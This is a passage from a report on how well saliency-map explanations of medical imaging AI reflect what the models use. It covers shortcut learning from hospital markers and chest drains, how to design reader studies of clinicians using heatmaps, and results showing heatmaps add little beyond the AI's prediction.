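The average hides large differences between findings. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States and tested it there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The hottest point of its Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologist's box for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the NIH, but only 5.3% of pleural thickening cases in Hanoi. The two figures come from different hospitals, but size and shape probably explain much of the gap. An enlarged heart is large and sits near the middle of the film, while thickened pleura is often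 a thin strip at the edge of the lung. Small targets were also a problem in *SHAMSUL* (2023), where four explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, all failed to identify anything medically significant for lung lesions.

A heatmap is not always better placed when the model is more confident. At Stanford, the DenseNet's hit rate was 54.1% over all the outlined findings and 68.7% over those it scored highly enough to report. Chapagai and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that divides the image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. Its hit rate was lower over the findings it reported (15.1%) than over all findings (36.8%).

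The transformer classified films almost as well as the DenseNet, with an average AUC of 0.837 against 0.847 at the NIH. But on 520 Stanford findings that radiologists had also marked, the transformer's Grad-CAM hit rate was 38.1%, against 57.5% for the DenseNet and 88.8% for the radiologists. These figures cover a different mix of findings from the nine-finding averages. A manufacturer could switch to a newer network and lose little accuracy but make the heatmap considerably worse. If a product gets a new model, the hospital should ask for new localisation results.

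The general-purpose chatbots available in 2025 were also less accurate than radiologists at locating findings. Gosai and colleagues told three models which finding was present and asked them to name the grid square where it was most prominent. GPT-5 was right 49.7% of the time, GPT-4 39.1%, and MedGemma, a model specialised for medicine, 17.7%. These answers are predictions of where the disease lies, not attributions, so they don't show what the models would rely on to make a diagnosis.

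A system can achieve a high hit rate by knowing where a disease usually appears, without finding it in the patient being examined. GPT-4 scored 89.1% on enlarged hearts, and it consistently named squares in the centre of the film. The fixed average mask used by Arun and colleagues was so hard to beat for the same reason. A vendor's hit rate therefore means little unless the vendor also reports how a fixed guess scores for each finding.

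The reference outlines can also be weak. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) points out that a single radiologist drew each of the 984 boxes in the widely used NIH collection, after seeing the film's label. A radiologist who expects pneumonia may box the most likely shadow, and no second reader checked the boxes.

### What a well-placed patch proves

A heatmap can highlight the right place and still misrepresent what the model relied on. In a pneumothorax, the tip of a chest drain often lies in the pocket of air that the expert has outlined. If the model relies on the drain and the heatmap's hottest point falls on the tip, the tester still records a hit. An edge detector could also score hits there, although it doesn't use the model.

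A heatmap that highlights the wrong place can still accurately show what the model used. Heart failure often causes both an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, so a model might learn to use the size of the heart as evidence of oedema. A faithful heatmap for oedema would then highlight the heart and miss the area outlined in the lungs. Similarly, if the model relied on a hospital's marker in the corner of the film, a faithful heatmap would highlight the marker. Choosing a different attribution method to improve the localisation score would hide the shortcut without removing it.

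Testers can separate these cases by combining localisation with the deletion test, using random regions as the comparison.

| | Score falls clearly further | Score falls no further |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on the disease | The model uses something in this region, either the disease or an object such as a drain | The patch looks right but probably misdescribes the model |
| Patch elsewhere | The model probably uses a shortcut or an associated sign | The patch probably describes neither the disease nor the model |

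The right-hand column includes the word "probably" because a model may have several pieces of evidence for the same diagnosis. Removing one may then barely change the score, even if the model was using it.

### How chest X-ray models learned to recognise hospitals

The case for auditing models with heatmaps rests on shortcuts that occur in real data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's network. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of films from Mount Sinai, compared with 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. A model that could identify where a film came from could therefore use that as a strong predictor of pneumonia.

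The researchers trained a network to identify which hospital a film came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. They also ranked films from these two hospitals by each hospital's pneumonia rate alone, and got an AUC of 0.861 for predicting pneumonia.

A pneumonia model trained on films from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the two hospitals combined. The AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone. The combined AUC is higher than either because ranking Mount Sinai films above NIH films also raises it. On films from Indiana, where that ranking could not help, the AUC was 0.815.

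To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied how common pneumonia was at each. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model did better than one trained on equal rates on new films from the same two hospitals, but not on films from Indiana.

Heatmaps played only a small part in this work. The researchers made them for the network that recognised hospitals, dividing each of 100 NIH films into 49 regions. So many regions counted as evidence for the NIH that the researchers had to subtract the evidence for the other hospitals, and then the film's average, before features such as the left and right markers stood out. The heatmaps suggested that these markers were one visible clue to a film's origin, but did not show that the pneumonia model, a different network, used them. The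 evidence for the shortcut came from the AUCs and the controlled training sets.

Later studies found similar problems. In 2020, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported that AI for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays relied on shortcuts rather than signs of the disease. Badgeley and colleagues (2019) found that a model for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. The type of scanner may affect the whole image, in which case a faithful heatmap could not show this shortcut as a patch in one place.

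### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

Zech and colleagues already suspected that hospitals differed. An auditor with no such suspicion has a harder task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), including three of the researchers behind the 2018 randomisation tests, studied it in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays, from which a model estimates bone maturity. In the training set, they pasted the hospital tag "MGH" onto the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they added a striped pattern or blurred the background.

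They then checked that the model used the shortcut. They added the tag to films that had no tag and that the model had not classified as pre-puberty, and measured the share it now classified as pre-puberty. If the share was above 85%, they treated the model as relying on the tag. For the normal model they used as a comparison, the share was below 10%.

The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays as SSIM scores, where 1 means the images are identical. The first two columns compare the heatmap of a tagged film with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. The last column compares the two models' heatmaps of films without a tag.

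| Method | Similarity to ideal, model uses the tag | Similarity to ideal, model ignores the tag | Similarity between the two models on untagged films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

When an auditor knows about the tag and looks at tagged films, the heatmaps do highlight it. But they also highlight it considerably when the model ignores it, so an auditor could reject a sound model. Guided Backprop was the best at showing the tag, but it also came closest to showing it when the model ignored it. This is consistent with Guided Backprop behaving like an edge detector, since printed letters have sharp edges. On dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for the model that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the model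 that used it (0.71).

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last column that the heatmaps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. For Guided Backprop this follows directly, because the two models' heatmaps of ordinary films look much alike. The low values for the other methods mean that their heatmaps did differ, but an auditor could not learn much from the difference. Heatmaps also change when developers retrain the same network, and an untagged film contains no tag to highlight. The auditor rarely has a second, sound model for comparison.

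All the methods had trouble with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there. A blur has no outline, so an auditor who saw a highlighted patch over the background would not be able to tell what was wrong with it.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the model might rely on a shortcut. Whether or not they knew, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 without an explanation and 3, the middle of the scale, with SmoothGrad heatmaps. The heatmaps raised some doubt but didn't lead participants to reject the model. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, knew about possible shortcuts and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user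 affects the output.

This experiment used dog photographs and participants who were not recruited for medical expertise. Radiologists might do better on X-rays because they know which objects are not part of the disease, but they see drains and markers every day and may not find them suspicious. Adebayo and colleagues also did not test Grad-CAM or SHAP.

Other researchers judged some methods more favourably. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, found that SHAP and Attri-Net, a model designed to be interpretable, performed best and could reliably identify faulty behaviour. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may help with unknown shortcuts. It tests whether explanations contain a usable signal by comparing models that rely on a shortcut with models that do not. A hospital that has only the faulty model would still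 have to recognise that signal without the comparison.

### Tests that do not depend on heatmaps

Hospitals can look for shortcuts more directly by testing the model on films from elsewhere. This can also reveal failures that a heatmap doesn't show. When Chapagai and colleagues moved their DenseNet from NIH films to Stanford films, the share of oedema cases it caught fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, although its AUC for oedema was still 0.83. The model still ranked the films reasonably well, but nearly all the oedema films scored below the threshold that the researchers had set with NIH films.

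Testing a model at one outside hospital may not reveal a shortcut. The pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues trained only on NIH films had an AUC of 0.750 on NIH films and 0.725 on films from Indiana, a difference that could easily be chance, since Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia. The AUC was clearly worse at Mount Sinai, at 0.695. Outside testing can also miss a shortcut that exists at every hospital. Hospitals all over the world treat pneumothorax with chest drains, so a model that relies on drains might do well at all of them and still miss pneumothorax in untreated patients.

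Subgroup analysis can catch that kind of shortcut, as it did when Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared films with and without drains. Someone has to label the drains first, and public collections often lack these labels. *Detecting shortcuts in medical images* (2023) provides them for some of the pneumothorax films in public collections. A gap between subgroups doesn't prove there is a shortcut, because patients with drains may also have had larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to see.

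To find out whether the drain itself raises the score, the tester can change only the drain. The tag test by Adebayo and colleagues also works for this. Suppose a tester edits a drain into 200 drain-free films that the model classifies as negative. If 70 become positive, adding the drain was enough to reverse 35% of the results. The tester should also make a harmless edit of the same size, such as adding a piece of ECG cable. If that reverses only four results, the editing is probably not the cause.

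Generated counterfactual images can help find shortcuts that the tester hasn't thought of. A second network redraws a chest X-ray, changing as little as possible, until the model's output flips from negative to positive. The tester then compares the two versions. If the redrawn X-ray has a new marker in the corner but the lungs are unchanged, the model probably relies on the marker. But the second network also learns from real X-rays, in which chest drains and pneumothoraces occur together, so it may add both at once. The tester then has to add them separately to find out which one changed the score.

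A developer who finds a shortcut may not be able to remove it for good. *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-Ray Classification Under Distribution Shift* (Yang et al., 2023) applied five correction methods to models that used patients' demographic characteristics as shortcuts. The corrections could reduce unfair differences between groups on the original data, but the improvement often disappeared at other hospitals. A hospital should therefore repeat the tests on its own films after the developer reports a fix.

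### Many films or one patient

Heatmaps can help an auditor decide which of these tests to run. The auditor should choose films at random, including some that the model got wrong, and record what each highlighted patch covers. If the auditor suspects a shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise using films that contain it and computing the heatmap for the diagnosis that the shortcut would lead the model to make.

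A comparison group guards against false alarms. Suppose the patch covers the drain on 60 of 100 films that have a drain and a high pneumothorax score. If it also covers the drain on 55 of 100 films that have a drain and a low score, the method may highlight tubes regardless of the score. If it covers the drain on only 10 of the low-score films, the auditor has a good reason to edit drains into films and measure the effect.

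An auditor can tolerate errors in a few heatmaps, but a radiologist with one patient cannot average them away. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a heatmap can at least warn of a wrong result. For each finding that a model reported, they computed how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest:

E = share of the attribution that falls inside the chest ÷ share of the image that the chest occupies

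If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the attribution, E is 1.5. For the DenseNet, the median E was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, for both correct and wrong findings. The researchers then tested how well E separated correct findings from false alarms, compared with the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold.

| Hospital | AUC, heatmap on the chest | AUC, model's confidence |
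|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The heatmaps were better than guessing at telling false alarms from correct findings only in Hanoi, and even there they were less informative than the model's confidence. Of the findings the DenseNet reported in Hanoi, 56.6% were false alarms. The rate was 50.3% in the half with the most chest-centred heatmaps and 42.1% in the half with the highest confidence. Adding E to a warning system that already used confidence and was calibrated at the NIH made it slightly worse in Hanoi. The heatmaps had passed the randomisation test, so they did depend on what the model had learned.

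E is a crude measure, because a patch over the wrong lung counts as well placed. No radiologists took part, and a radiologist who checks a patch's exact position might catch errors that E misses. But the result fits the skin fold example, where the false evidence is also in the chest. For a single patient, a well-placed patch is therefore no reason to believe the score. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that a hospital with few labelled local films use them to reset the model's thresholds and confidence scores instead of calibrating its heatmaps.

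## Designing a study of clinicians using the explanation

To learn what a radiologist will do when an orange patch appears on the screen, a hospital or manufacturer needs a reader study, in which clinicians judge a fixed set of cases under controlled conditions. Tests on models and films cannot show this. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, distinguish a reader study from a survey of whether clinicians like a feature. Each reader interprets each image, for instance by rating how likely the disease is, and researchers can check the answers. A committee that runs no study of its own can still use the design choices to judge a vendor's study.

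### Which conditions to compare

The usual reader study has two arms, one without the AI and one with it, so it can't separate the effect of a heatmap from the effect of a score shown with it. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, six intensive-care doctors read each film unaided and then again with the AI's heatmaps. Any improvement could come from the AI's prediction, the location the heatmap highlights, or a second look at the film.

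A third arm, in which readers see the AI's prediction without the explanation, separates these effects. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with an explanation added. Without the third arm, the explanation would have seemed to raise accuracy by six percentage points instead of 0.8.

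The second and third arms should differ only in the heatmap. If readers in one arm see a score of 0.91 and those in the other see only the word "pneumothorax" and a heatmap, any difference in their performance could come from the score or the heatmap. Researchers who want to study both can use four conditions, as *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) did with everyday images: neither scores nor heatmaps, scores only, heatmaps only, or both.

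A hospital that has already decided to use the AI might drop the unaided arm. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) omitted this arm in *Fool Me Once?*, where 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with the AI's advice alone or with the advice plus a heatmap, a written explanation or both. This design isolates the effect of the explanations, but it cannot show whether the readers would have done better without the AI.

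### An uninformative heatmap as a control

Readers might improve with an explanation only because any coloured patch makes them look longer. Drug trials control for this kind of effect by giving some patients a placebo, and Kosch (2022) describes the equivalent for software, a system presented as having the function under test when it doesn't. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019) compared people who got no explanation, an empty one or a real one from a nutrition app. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used a similar control for written explanations and attributed a rise in confidence to the presence of text rather than its content. Their judges were language models standing in for people, so clinicians might react differently.

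For a chest X-ray study, the simplest control is to pair each film with the heatmap of another patient for whom the AI returned the same result. The colours and soft borders are then as realistic as in the arm that sees the original heatmaps. Some swapped patches will still cover the disease, because pneumothoraces often occur in similar places, so researchers should measure the overlap and swap again where it is large. The artificial maps that Wollek and colleagues used would be a poor control, because they showed the reader exactly where the air was.

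The study still needs an arm with the AI alone in addition to the control arm. Otherwise, if readers do better with real heatmaps than with swapped ones, the real heatmaps may have helped or the swapped ones may have done harm. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) used maps of whatever stood out visually, regardless of the model, and in one experiment people who saw them predicted the model's decisions worse than people who saw no explanation. Readers should therefore do better with the real heatmap than with either the score alone or the swapped heatmap. If real and swapped heatmaps improve readings equally, the improvement did not come from the heatmap's content.

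A study's result can depend on the choice of comparison. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies of saliency maps, found that whether the maps seemed useful depended heavily on the control condition. Some studies compared the performance of people who saw the maps with random guessing, which is easy to beat.

Readers in the control arm see false heatmaps and have to believe that they are real. Researchers should therefore use stored films, so that no patient's care depends on a false heatmap, and tell the readers about the deception afterwards.

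### Enough cases on which the AI is wrong

If a model is right on 95% of films, it will be wrong on about five in a random set of 100. Adding readers produces more readings of those five films but doesn't add model errors to study. Researchers therefore usually include more wrong outputs than clinicians would normally see. Kayser and colleagues set the AI's accuracy at 70%. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to identify fake hotel reviews. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half, although its normal accuracy was 86%.

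If a study includes more AI mistakes than normal work would, readers who notice them may stop following the AI. Kayser and colleagues set the AI's accuracy at 70% partly to avoid making it look too unreliable. The overall accuracy in such a study also doesn't predict accuracy in normal work. To estimate that, a hospital must weight the results by the AI's real error rate.

Researchers should report results separately for correct outputs, false alarms and misses. Some software may show no heatmap when its result is negative. If such software missed a pneumothorax, the clinician would have no highlighted area to examine and might find its absence reassuring.

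A study of heatmaps needs to test directly whether they affect responses to right and wrong advice differently, because separate results for each are easy to misread. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, a statistically significant change, while the share of wrong advice that participants overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not significant. A direct test found no significant difference between the two effects, so participants may have accepted slightly more advice of both kinds rather than become better at telling good advice from bad.

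### The trouble with staged errors

Many researchers create the AI's wrong outputs themselves. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) gave six radiologists sham AI results for 90 chest X-rays and made 12 of the results wrong on purpose. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* used hand-drawn boxes to imitate an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Staging the errors lets researchers choose their number and kind, and it works reasonably well when clinicians see only a label.

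Creating an error by changing the model's result but keeping its original heatmap can ruin a study of heatmaps. Suppose the model correctly gives a chest X-ray a score of 0.91 for pneumothorax, and its heatmap highlights the rim of air. If the researchers change the result to "no pneumothorax", the reader sees a negative result next to the highlighted air, and the contradiction exposes the error. A model that had really missed the air would be much less likely to highlight it so neatly.

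The same happens with false alarms. If the researchers change a score of 0.04 to 0.91, the heatmap may cover a shoulder, and the reader will reject the result at once. In a real false alarm caused by a skin fold, the heatmap would cover the fold and look convincing. Readers who see only the score get no such clues, so the study would overstate how well heatmaps expose errors.

Drawing a convincing patch for every staged error can bias the result the other way, exaggerating the harm that heatmaps do. Kayser and colleagues used a model's real outputs and had three radiologists rate how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. Explanations of wrong advice generally contained much less than explanations of correct advice. The researchers call a poorly rated explanation of wrong advice "revealing", because it can help the reader spot the error, and a highly rated one "misleading".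 A study that stages only misleading patches leaves out the errors that a heatmap could help readers catch.

Researchers should therefore run the finished software on a large collection of films with known diagnoses, sample from the films it gets wrong, and show each wrong output with its own heatmap. They should not select errors by how the heatmaps look, or the mix will again be artificial. Kayser and colleagues deliberately spread their ratings evenly, which helps compare good and bad explanations but doesn't show how often each occurs. If real errors are too scarce, a weaker version of the same model will produce more, with matching heatmaps, although the errors may be of a different kind.

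### Who reads, and when they see the AI

In a human-first study, the reader records a diagnosis, sees the AI's output and may then revise the diagnosis. In an AI-first study, the reader sees the output from the start. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Twenty used the human-first order and four the AI-first order, so some used both. The human-first order lets researchers see what the AI changed. If a reader agrees with the AI in an AI-first study, researchers can't tell whether the AI persuaded the reader or the reader would have given the same answer anyway.

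Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may protect clinicians against bad advice. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which makes people engage with a problem instead of just accepting the AI's answer, among the measures that improved appropriate reliance. A study in which clinicians answer first may therefore underestimate automation bias for a product that shows its heatmap as soon as the film opens.

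The study should show radiologists the AI's output before or after they judge a film, whichever the hospital will do. If the hospital will show it before, the radiologists can judge the same films without AI in a separate session. But a radiologist may judge the same film differently on two days even without AI, so some of the difference between sessions may not be due to the AI.

The readers should also resemble the eventual users, but 20 of the 22 studies recruited novices. In *Evidence-based XAI*, Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024) propose a ten-level ranking of evidence, from meta-analyses at the top to expert opinion at the bottom. A randomised study of new patients in real clinical settings is at level 2, a randomised laboratory study in which practitioners judge past cases is at level 4, and a study with lay people is at level 6. They admit that the ranking is partly arbitrary,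 but it is a quick way to gauge the strength of a vendor's evidence.

Readers with medical training may still differ from the clinicians who will use the AI, so a study needs to include residents if they cover the night shift. Kayser and colleagues recruited people with training in chest X-rays who were not specialist radiologists, because they expected this group to engage with the AI without relying on it completely, so their results may not apply to specialists. In a mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience, but misled the most experienced less.

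Clinicians who take part in the study should not have helped build the system. In the reader study of *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, three of the six ophthalmologists were among the paper's authors. Participants also need practice cases beforehand, so that they don't learn to use the heatmap during the study.

### Separate groups or a crossover

Researchers can randomly assign readers to separate arms or use a crossover, in which every reader works in every arm. A crossover needs fewer readers because each reader's skill affects all the arms. With separate groups of six radiologists, one exceptional reader could create an apparent benefit.

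The weakness of a crossover study is that readers change during the study. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), every participant first read breast images unaided, then with the AI's suggestions, then with more and more explanation. An improvement at the end could come from practice, so the order should vary between readers.

Readers may also remember cases from an earlier session. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* notes that researchers often leave at least a month between two readings of the same case. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* dealt with both problems by splitting its prostate scans into two groups. Readers used the AI for one group in the first session and for the other group four weeks later.

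A human-first study can avoid repeated readings altogether. The first answer on each film serves as the unaided reading, and researchers rotate the other three conditions:

| Readers | Films 1–40 | Films 41–80 | Films 81–120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Score alone | Score and heatmap | Score and swapped heatmap |
| Group 2 | Score and heatmap | Score and swapped heatmap | Score alone |
| Group 3 | Score and swapped heatmap | Score alone | Score and heatmap |

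Each film appears in all three conditions, but each reader sees it only once. The order of the three sets should be random for each reader. A reader who has just seen 40 swapped heatmaps may still ignore the real ones. Kayser and colleagues told participants that each condition used a different AI and made them take three-minute breaks. If pilot readers still distrust the real heatmaps after seeing swapped ones, it is safer to use a separate group of readers for each condition.

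### Why films count as well as readers

If ten readers judge 20 films on which the AI is wrong, the 200 readings are not independent, because one deceptive skin fold can mislead all ten readers. The hospital wants to know how other radiologists will do with other patients, so the study has to sample both readers and films from larger populations, and the analysis has to allow for variation in both. Petrick and colleagues call this a multi-reader multi-case study.

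Suppose every reader judges every film with and without the heatmap. The variance of the heatmap's average effect is then roughly

σ_R² / R + σ_F² / F + σ_E² / (R × F)

where R is the number of readers and F the number of films, σ_R is how much the effect varies between readers, σ_F is how much it varies between films, and σ_E is the remaining noise in single readings. Suppose these three are 5, 20 and 40 percentage points.

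| Readers | Films | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2.5 + 20 + 8 = 30.5 | 5.5 points |
| 20 | 20 | 1.25 + 20 + 4 = 25.25 | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 40 | 2.5 + 10 + 4 = 16.5 | 4.1 points |

Doubling the number of films lowers the standard error a lot here, whereas doubling the number of readers barely changes it. An analyst who treated the original 200 readings as independent would calculate a standard error of 3.2 points instead of the correct 5.5. A nine-point effect would then look convincing when it could easily be due to chance.

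Kayser and colleagues used a regression with a random effect for each participant and each image, which accounts for differences in participants' skill and in how difficult the images are. Petrick and colleagues point to free software, such as iMRMC, for planning and analysing such studies.

### Corrected mistakes and abandoned right answers

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance with two shares, both of which require the reader's first answer:

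- Share corrected: of the cases in which the reader was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the reader switched to the right answer. They call this relative AI reliance.
- Share held: of the cases in which the reader was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the reader kept the right answer. They call this relative self-reliance.

Cases in which the reader and the AI agree from the start don't count when measuring reliance. If a radiologist diagnoses a pneumothorax and keeps that diagnosis after the AI agrees, nobody can tell whether the radiologist relied on the AI.

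In the following invented study, readers make 400 readings with the AI's score alone and 400 with the score and a heatmap. For simplicity, their first answers are equally good in both arms, and they never change an answer that matches the AI's.

| First answer | AI | Readings per arm | Right at the end, score alone | Right at the end, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 200 | 200 | 200 |
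| Wrong | Right | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | 60 | 48 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 400 | 300 (75%) | 308 (77%) |

The readers were right in 280 readings (70%) before they saw the AI, so accuracy rises at each step. With the heatmap, the share corrected rises from 40 of 80 (50%) to 60 of 80 (75%), but the share held falls from 60 of 80 (75%) to 48 of 80 (60%). Readers corrected 20 more mistakes and abandoned 12 more right answers.

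Simpler measures hide this conflict. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their answer to the AI's. Here it rises from 60 of 400 readings (15%) to 92 (23%), which shows that the heatmap made the AI more influential but not whether that was good. Adding the two shares, as some researchers do, gives a rise from 125 to 135 and hides the loss. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this conflict in practice, as explanations with examples improved one share and worsened the other.

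The two shares leave out cases where the reader changes an answer that first agreed with the AI's. Both may mistake a skin fold for a pneumothorax, and the reader may correct the mistake after the heatmap draws attention to the fold. Or both may be right, but the reader abandons the correct answer because the heatmap highlights the chest drain. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these changes because they don't regard them as reliance, but a hospital should count them separately because they affect patients.

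The shares can also depend on very few cases. Each participant in the hotel-review experiment got eight pieces of wrong advice. People were right at first a little over half the time, so the share of correct answers a participant kept after wrong advice would typically be based on about four reviews, and one changed answer would move it by about 25 percentage points.

### Time, confidence, trust and comprehension

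Decisions should be the main outcome, but a study can easily record other things too, such as time per film. A heatmap may slow readers down even if it improves nothing. Kayser and colleagues measured 36.0 seconds per film with the AI's advice alone and 39.6 with a heatmap. They also asked after every case how useful the explanation had been, partly to make participants engage with it. Clinicians aren't asked this in a busy reading room, so a study that asks may overestimate how closely they look at heatmaps in practice.

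Readers' confidence is worth recording before and after they see the AI's output, and worth analyzing separately for right and wrong final answers. A useful heatmap would make readers more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong. If confidence rises equally in both cases, the heatmap has reassured readers without helping them tell whether they are right.

Stated trust is measured with a questionnaire, such as the one in which Schemmer and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with statements like "I think I can trust the AI." The answers predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), stated trust had a correlation of 0.425 with following the AI's advice, so it explained about 18% of the variation in following advice. People may also follow advice they should reject, so a trust score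 cannot replace the two reliance shares.

The study should test whether clinicians understand the model, because people can feel they understand one when they don't. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), participants saw an image, with or without a saliency map, and guessed which of two labels the AI had chosen. A hospital could similarly hide the pneumothorax score and ask readers what the AI had concluded. The test should include many films the AI got wrong, because otherwise readers could do well just by diagnosing the patient. Kayser and colleagues doubt that this kind of test suits radiology, where predictions are nuanced and explanations complex. A hospital that uses it anyway should run it after the diagnostic readings, so that it doesn't train readers to study the heatmaps.

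## What heatmaps do to clinicians' decisions

In experiments that compare an AI's prediction alone with the same prediction plus a heatmap, the prediction usually accounts for most of the change in clinicians' decisions. Heatmaps and similar marks have brought small gains when the AI was usually or always right. Two experiments found that heatmaps did little or nothing to protect clinicians from the AI's errors, while a small study from Milan found that they halved the rate at which radiologists followed bad advice.

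### Grading brain tumours

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024), neurosurgeons were right on 82.5% of scans unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% once they had also seen a heatmap. The readers were 12 attending neurosurgeons, two fellows and 21 residents in Canada. Each read 25 MRI scans of gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and decided whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the highest grade, or a lower-grade glioma. They answered three times for every scan, first unaided, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and finally after seeing the heatmap. The researchers did more than most to rule out an unfaithful map by comparing 16 attribution methods and choosing SmoothGrad, whose maps best reflected how the model reached its decisions.

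The last gain, of 0.8 percentage points, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). The AI alone was right on 88.0% of the scans, and the doctors were not significantly more accurate than the AI, with or without the heatmap. If the heatmaps had shown the doctors when to overrule the AI, the doctors should have been more accurate than it was.

Jin and colleagues also published how often the doctors and the AI were right at each step, so we can look separately at the scans the AI got wrong. The table pools all the doctors' readings, so its totals differ slightly from the averages above, which weight each doctor equally.

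| Readings the doctor got right | Unaided | With the prediction | With the prediction and the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (670 readings) | 576 (86%) | 612 (91%) | 616 (92%) |
| AI wrong (89 readings) | 50 (56%) | 42 (47%) | 43 (48%) |

When the AI was wrong, its prediction led the doctors to lose eight right answers. After seeing the heatmap, they corrected three mistakes on these scans but abandoned two right answers, a net gain of one. Across all the scans, they changed only 13 answers after seeing a heatmap. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates the study as having a low risk of bias and notes that 31% of these changes were for the worse.

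The second row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The AI was wrong on only three of the 25 scans, so all 89 readings come from three patients, and Jin and colleagues question the recorded diagnosis of one of them. The fixed order may also have hidden an effect of the heatmap, because the doctors had already answered twice before seeing it and may have been reluctant to change their minds again. The study therefore does not show what would happen with a product that displays the heatmap straight away. No radiologists took part, and the doctors had no information about the patients beyond the scans.

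Interviews with five of the doctors suggest why the heatmaps changed so little. The maps showed where an important feature was but not what it was. One neurosurgeon wondered whether a highlighted area was dead tissue at the centre of the tumour, then noticed that a larger area of dead tissue was not highlighted.

The doctors also rated how closely each map matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10. In the examples Jin and colleagues published, the map for one wrong prediction scored 6.65 and the map for one right prediction scored 3.13. A doctor who trusted the AI more when the map matched their judgement would have been misled on both scans.

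### Correct marks and less specialised doctors

The clearest benefit appeared in an experiment where the AI's advice was always correct. Gaube and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, asked radiologists and doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from a chest X-ray and a short case description. Each case came with written findings and a diagnosis, both verified by experts. The researchers varied whether a mark on the X-ray showed where the condition was, and whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human radiologist. They analysed only six cases because one X-ray was normal and a technical fault had removed the mark from another.

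With the marks, the accuracy of the internal and emergency doctors was 5.66% higher, which was statistically significant (p = 0.042). The radiologists' accuracy was 3.41% higher, which was not (p = 0.120). The published model does not test the difference between these two gains, so the results do not show that marks help non-specialists more than specialists. The radiologists also had less room to improve, and on the hardest film the marks seemed to help them considerably too.

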